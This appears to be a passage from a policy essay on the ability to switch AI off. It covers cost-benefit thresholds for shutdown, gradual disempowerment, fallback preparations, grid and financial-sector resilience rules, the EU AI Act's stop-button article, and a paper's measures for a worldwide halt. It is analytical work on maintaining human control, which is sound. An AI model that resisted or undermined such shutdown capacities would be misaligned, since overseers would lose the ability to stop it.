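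This may matter most when the evidence of danger and dependence on AI grow together. Suppose that in the first year the threshold for switching AI off is a 1% chance of disaster and the best estimate is 0.5%, so officials leave it on. Five years later, researchers put the chance at 10%, but greater dependence has raised the threshold to 20%, so officials leave it on again. They have applied the rule correctly both times, even though the estimated chance of disaster has risen twentyfold.

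If they made a mistake, it was treating the two decisions as separate. Carrying on in the first year also made it harder to stop later, and they should have taken that into account. Barnett recommends acting early for much the same reason, since nobody knows where the points of no return are. But if the danger turns out to be small, a country that held back will have given up useful technology for nothing. That is a better argument for preparations that give up little than for an early ban, and Barnett's own recommendations are mostly of this kind, such as keeping track of AI chips.

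A stop also has to be quicker than the harm:

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Dependence can lengthen both the time to decide, because more people object, and the time to stop, because more systems need a replacement. Automatic limits can shorten the process by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands it. A late stop may still prevent part of the harm. If a fraction $f$ has already happened, the threshold becomes

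$$p^*=\frac{C}{(1-f)H}.$$

With a cost of 200 and half the harm already done, it doubles from 20% to 40%.

Slow stops are usually cheaper, so officials may have to choose between saving money and preventing more of the harm. Suppose a disaster with probability $p$ would cause 1000 units of harm. An abrupt shutdown costs 200 units and prevents all the harm, while a six-month withdrawal costs 20 and prevents only 20% of it. The expected net gain is $1000p-200$ from the abrupt shutdown and $200p-20$ from the withdrawal. At a 15% chance of disaster, the abrupt shutdown loses 50 on average, while the withdrawal gains 10. The withdrawal is worth doing above 10%, and the abrupt shutdown becomes the better choice above 22.5%.

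A removal that takes seven months, like the Pentagon's removal of Claude, would be too slow for a system that could do most of its damage in a week.

Under the same formula, stopping one company does not always require less evidence than stopping them all. Suppose that stopping one company costs 20, a tenth of the cost of stopping them all, but its models account for only a tenth of the total danger. The threshold is then $20/100$, or 20%, the same as for stopping every company at a cost of 200. Stopping one company requires less evidence only if its share of the danger is larger than its share of the cost.

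### Does a large enough harm settle it?

Someone might object that dependence doesn't matter if the harm at stake is human extinction. If $H$ rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, a cost of 200 gives a threshold of only 0.02%. Druzin and colleagues similarly argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI because the harm would be so great, even though scientists do not agree on how likely it is.

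The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the decision depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. Engineers can estimate a one-in-5,000 chance of a pump failing because they have seen thousands of pumps. No similar record exists for AI catastrophes, and an expert may be unable to say whether the chance is 2%, 0.02% or much less. Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree the chance is not zero. That claim is too weak to settle the decision, since the same could be said of many technologies that nobody wants to ban.

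A second problem is that stopping AI could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose it brings a probability $e$ of a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, in addition to its ordinary cost. The condition becomes

$$p>e+\frac{C}{H}.$$

As $H$ grows, $C/H$ shrinks towards zero, but $e$ does not change. A large enough harm makes ordinary costs such as lost profits and late deliveries irrelevant, but it does not remove the risk that the shutdown will be a disaster too. When Kaczynski says that turning the machines off would amount to "suicide", he is in effect claiming that $e$ would eventually be close to 1.

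For AI in 2026, $e$ looks very small. Societies have held together through blackouts, though people died, and hardly any essential service depends on language models as much as it does on electricity. If a credible warning of extinction came now, the harm from switching AI off would not be a good reason to ignore it, and the hard question would be whether to believe the warning. That could change if hospitals and grid operators came to rely on AI and stopped maintaining their other methods. Druzin and colleagues want regulation before that happens, so their fear of what unplugging AI would do is consistent with their argument from the size of the harm AI could cause.

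### Who decides and who pays

The thresholds so far are for someone who counts everybody's losses equally, but the people who make real decisions bear only some of those losses. Take the case where society would lose 200 by stopping the system and 1,000 in a disaster, which puts its threshold at 20%. The company that runs the system might lose only 50 by stopping it. Suppose a disaster would take everything the company owned, worth 100, and the other 900 would fall on people elsewhere. The company's threshold is then $50/100$, or 50%, so a selfish board would keep the system running at a 40% chance of disaster.

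This difference remains even when the risk is extinction. An executive who would die with everyone else has a strong personal reason to avoid it, but that reason reflects the loss of one life rather than billions. A person willing to take a 1% risk of death for an enormous reward might expose the whole world to the same risk.

The bias can also go the other way. A regulator who would be blamed for a disaster but not for an unnecessary shutdown will want to switch AI off too early. Giving the decision to people who are accountable for both mistakes would help, though it is hard to think of an office that is accountable for both.

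Competition makes stopping harder, because a company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and the danger remains. Druzin and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory where everyone would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Barnett insists on international inspection for the same reason. A government willing to accept the losses from a stop that works may still refuse one that its rivals will ignore.

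### When nobody has to seize control

All these calculations assume there is an event to prevent. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any such event, and without any AI resisting or seeking power.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to keep these people reasonably healthy and content. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work, and often treat them worse. If AI came to do most work more cheaply than people, many other institutions would also have less reason to treat people well.

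This dependence could develop without anyone planning it. A company replaces some staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are good. Each decision may be sensible on its own. But companies can use their growing wealth to influence governments, and governments that rely on AI for revenue have less reason to restrain the companies. People may keep all their formal rights, including the right to switch AI off, but lose the power to enforce them.

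In this case, people would come to need AI more while institutions came to need people less. Most of the evidence about outages and withdrawals concerns only the first change. Winner's electricity company, which could lose a household with little effect, is a small example of the second.

Safety plans that rely on shutdown offer little protection against this process, because nothing triggers an alarm and no single model is at fault. Anyone who applied the test $pH>C$ to each step would probably find that reversing it does more harm than good, because one company's return to human staff would change very little while the others kept using AI.

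I think a critic should reply that the weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people's influence comes from their labour. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich democracies, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that a state that needed nobody's work might not keep holding fair elections. We can't settle this from history, because no large society has been able to do without most of its people's labour.

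Sienicki and Sienicki are also cautious. They think handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the authority and institutions to take those decisions back. They suggest asking whether the arrangement can be reversed in practice, rather than whether somebody has a nominal right to reverse it. This test is useful because it can be applied long before anything dramatic happens. If a tax office gives its assessments to AI, for instance, one can ask how many employees could still do them by hand, and what would happen to revenue while they did.

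### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect none of this to happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say that turning AI methods into products is slower than improving the methods, and that getting people and organisations to change how they work is slower still. They expect this last stage to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took roughly forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rearrange the building, the machines and the work as well as replace the steam engine with an electric motor.

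Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people will hand over control as readily as the pessimists suppose, because a company that can't control its AI will usually find it too unreliable to be worth using. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than rely entirely on restraining one superintelligent system.

If AI spreads slowly, stopping it will cause little disruption for years, and people will have time to notice mistakes and prepare substitutes. Surveys from 2026 largely support this slow pace, since most American employees still used AI at work only occasionally or not at all.

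There are exceptions, though, even among organisations one would expect to be slow. The Pentagon, known for cumbersome purchasing, came to rely on Claude in little more than a year. A few critical organisations can become dependent quickly while average use across the economy remains low.

A slow start also doesn't limit how deep the dependence eventually goes. Electricity spread slowly, yet it became Winner's main example of something people can't do without. Having to rearrange factories slowed the switch to electricity and also made it hard to undo. An owner who had scrapped the steam engine and laid out a new building around electric motors could not return to steam in a week.

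## Can a society keep the ability to switch AI off?

A factory owner who changed to electric motors could have kept the old steam engine in working order, but it would have taken up floor space, and somebody would have had to maintain the boiler and remember how to run it. Organisations that depend on AI face a similar choice about whether to keep a *fallback*, a substitute that they prepare and test in advance so that they can stop a system without too much harm. With a good fallback, officials also need less evidence of danger to justify ordering a stop.

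### Ways to make a stop affordable

A second supplier is usually the quickest fallback. Switching takes minutes if an organisation has already connected the rival model to its data, tried its prompts on both models and obtained any security approvals. The Pentagon relied on a single model and had to do much of this work after deciding to drop it. The preparation costs money, and someone has to repeat part of it whenever either supplier changes its model. A backup that nobody uses can also stop working without anyone noticing. The payments company Form3 says it runs its services on several cloud suppliers at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Ordinary traffic then tests every supplier each day.

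If only a company's newest model is faulty, the company may be able to return to the previous one. Storing an old model costs very little. Running it for millions of customers takes many chips, but withdrawing the new model frees the ones it was using. Customers may find it harder to go back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it in 2025, but after two years, much of what customers had built around an old model would probably be gone.

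Neither of these helps if all advanced models are dangerous. People then have to work without AI, and because they can seldom keep up by hand, they need a written procedure for deciding what to drop. For example, if an AI system sorts 1,000 hospital referrals a day and the staff can sort only 200, the procedure should set out how to find the urgent ones first. Writing the procedure costs little, but keeping it up to date and training new staff to use it is a permanent expense. There is fairly good evidence that manual working can succeed where people still know the job. Maersk's employees kept most of its cargo moving with paper and spreadsheets, but some Spanish emergency crews had old radios that they did not know how to use.

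Staff therefore need practice as well as instructions, particularly since some studies suggest that people who work with AI lose skills or never acquire them. An employer could ask everyone to do part of their work unaided. If AI makes people $m$ times as fast, and they spend a fraction $f$ of their time working without it, they lose

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

of their output. Programmers who work four times as fast with AI and spend one working day in twenty without it would lose 3.75%. However fast the AI became, the loss could not exceed 5%. Nobody knows whether one day in twenty is enough to keep a programmer's skills. Aviation has faced the problem for longer, and since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Practice also does nothing about numbers. A company that has cut its support staff from 700 to 50 will have 50 well-practised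 people and far too many customers.

A rehearsed shutdown tests all these preparations together. An organisation switches a system off for an hour at a quiet time, records what stops, improves the fallback and tries again for longer. Netflix has for years used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down some of its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the consequences. An hour a month is about 0.6% of working time, so little work is lost even if nobody gets anything done during the drill. But an hour-long drill will not reveal problems that take longer to appear, so a serious test would occasionally have to last for days. A hospital would have to start with tasks where a failure could not hurt anyone. Winner proposed unplugging systems for a while to learn what people need from them, which is a reason to hold drills even when no shutdown is expected.

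### The rule in electricity grids

Electricity grids have a rule about spare capacity that AI services lack. The rule, called N−1, requires a grid of N components to keep working after losing any one of them. Control-room computers calculate where power would flow if any one line, transformer or large generator failed, and check whether anything else would be overloaded. If so, operators adjust how much each power station produces before anything fails. After a real failure, they have a limited time to return the grid to a state where it could survive another.

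The blackout of 1965 began with the kind of failure this rule is meant to contain, when the loss of one of the five lines to Toronto made the other four disconnect as well. For $n$ identical lines, each able to carry $c$, the rule limits the total flow $F$ to

$$F\le (n-1)\,c.$$

With five lines, each can therefore run at no more than 80% of its capacity, and with two, at no more than 50%. Spare capacity is expensive, especially where there are few alternatives.

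ChatGPT had a 77% share of visits in April 2025. If it had failed and all its users had gone elsewhere, the other large AI services would have had to handle more than four times their usual visits. The market has changed since then, and visits are only a rough guide to computing load, but a large supplier's customers can't all count on switching to its smaller rivals.

A grid also has an operator who can see the whole network and order power stations to change their output. Nobody has that job for AI, so a bank can't find out how many others rely on the same backup.

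N−1 has a limit too, because it covers only the loss of one component at a time. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, many generators disconnected in quick succession. Grids therefore also need power stations that can start without outside electricity. The equivalent for AI would be a way of working that uses no AI.

### Exit plans in finance

Financial firms have some of the strictest legal duties to prepare for losing a technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to "put in place exit strategies" for technology services that support their critical or important functions. Firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming their customers. Their exit plans must be "sufficiently tested" and identify another supplier or a way to bring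 the work in-house. Before signing a contract, a firm must consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable", but it may still sign after weighing the alternatives.

These duties would presumably cover a bank that used a language model for a critical function. They resemble the preparations the Pentagon lacked, and they make it easier to stop using one company's AI. But they apply only to finance, and a bank can satisfy them by planning to move to another AI company. Contracts must also provide for a "mandatory adequate transition period", in which the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves. That suits a commercial dispute or a gradual decline in quality, but a government that had found a model to be dangerous would not want it to keep running until every bank had moved.

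DORA gives regulators something like a view of the whole network. Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and show it to regulators on request. Regulators could use these registers to count how many firms rely on the same supplier.

Britain supervises some of the suppliers themselves. The Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. The first designations, announced in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing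 the total to nine.

None of the nine designated companies is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but regulators oversee only the systemic services that the nine provide to the financial sector. Regulators can gather information, assess how well a supplier would recover from a disruption, and make and enforce rules for it, but they do not supply banks with a substitute. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning.

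Those firms often know little about the AI they buy, which makes it hard to prepare a substitute. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 53% of the AI systems firms rated most important used AI from outside suppliers, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

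In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England said that the AI Consortium, a group of public and private bodies, was working on the risk of relying on too few model suppliers.

### A stop button without a substitute

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts "in a safe state". High-risk systems include some of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Suppliers have to provide these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much control is enough.

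The rule does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for many of these systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons included late technical standards and a heavier than expected burden on companies. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

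Article 14 covers whether someone can stop the system and whether it stops safely, but it does not require anyone to provide a substitute. If a hospital's triage software halts safely, the patients still need someone to assess them. Another article of the Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require them. Someone with a stop button and no fallback may be too afraid of the consequences to press it, which is the situation Winner described.

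In the United States, Montana came close to requiring both an off switch and a fallback for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. A bill introduced there in 2025 would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Under the introduced text, published by Legiplex (2025), operators would also have had to test a plan every year for continuing to operate "without the use of the artificial intelligence system". This is close to the fallback that the European rules leave out.

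Montana legislators removed the shutdown requirement from the bill before passing it. The resulting law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. An operator may write the policy after deploying the AI, by which time the people who used to do the job may have left.

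In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Congress had not enacted a general shutdown requirement for AI by early December 2026.

### What a worldwide halt would need

These laws deal with one organisation or system at a time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) considers what governments would need for a coordinated halt. It lists three capacities: restricting training, inference, and post-training (further work that changes a model after its main training). Restricting inference and post-training matters most once someone has trained a dangerous model.

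The paper lists 35 measures that could support these capacities and grades how ready the technology is for each.

| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacles | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting down chip factories |
| Medium: significant work needed | 12 | Moving AI chips into registered data centres, protecting models from theft |
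| Low: no working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their own location, models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |

A high grade means that governments could adopt a measure without inventing anything, whether or not they have done so. Some of the measures, such as espionage and outside testing of models, already exist. Tracking chip shipments also has a high grade, but the paper still urges governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally. Most of the plans for a halt that it examines rely on some measures with low grades. The grades are well over a year old, and some of the technology may have improved since then.

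According to the paper, shutting down AI in an emergency would be fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, nobody knows whether a shutdown is possible. The paper's ideas for further research include turning off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either could do far more damage than losing the AI's services, and would deliberately cause something close to apraxia.

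Barnett and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, to stop a failure caused by AI from spreading. Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too steeply. But none of the 35 measures would give a hospital or a bank a way to work without a model that governments had halted. They do say that a halt should preserve AI's benefits, and some of their plans would let approved uses continue. That would reduce the need for substitutes, provided the approved models were safe.

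### The case against paying for fallbacks

A fallback costs money every year, even when nobody needs it. Suppose it costs 2 units a year and reduces the cost of a stop from 200 to 50. Counting only that saving, it pays for itself if the chance of a stop is more than 2/150, or about 1.3%, a year. A fallback such as a second supplier or a manual procedure is also useful during ordinary outages, which makes it more worthwhile.

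This calculation also leaves out the stops that officials would make only if they had a fallback. A 10% chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 is an expected loss of 100. Officials would leave the system on if stopping it cost 200, but would stop it if a fallback reduced that cost to 50. These figures are invented, and a fallback that costs 20 a year would be much harder to justify, so it makes sense to build fallbacks first for the services where a stop would do the most harm.

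Competition may lead companies to drop even a worthwhile fallback. A company that pays for spare staff and a second supplier has higher costs than its rivals, and its customers can't see the difference until something fails. This is a good argument for legal duties, since a rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of going without a fallback. Such a rule does less about foreign competitors, and companies may write exit plans that satisfy an inspector but would not work. A regulator could test these plans by watching a drill. Getting such rules passed is harder, as the changes to Montana's bill and the delay to Article 14 suggest.

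Using several suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to, because they can share a flaw. Two AI services that are each down 0.5% of the time would be down together only 0.0025% of the time if their failures were unrelated. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud company they both use, they are down together at least 0.05% of the time, twenty times as much. Companies can reduce this risk by choosing suppliers that use different clouds. They can't do much about a weakness in the training methods everyone uses, so an essential service should have at least one fallback that doesn't depend on advanced AI.

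The objection I find hardest to answer is that governments may misuse an off switch if using it causes them little disruption. Iran's rulers could keep the global internet cut off for months partly because they had a domestic network to fall back on. A government with its own protected AI could likewise cut off everyone else's during protests. Montana's rule is part of a Right to Compute Act, which limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", but argue that waiting would make more intrusive measures necessary.

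A fallback, such as a hospital's manual procedure, is much harder for a government to abuse than a central switch, such as a control built into every data centre. The fallback gives ministers no new power, and people with their own substitute lose less if a government cuts off their AI. A law could let officials use a central switch for a few days in an emergency and require a court's approval for anything longer. It could also make them stop the government's own AI at the same time, so that the government faced the same disruption. But a government that controls its courts could ignore these limits, which is a reason to build up fallbacks before central switches.
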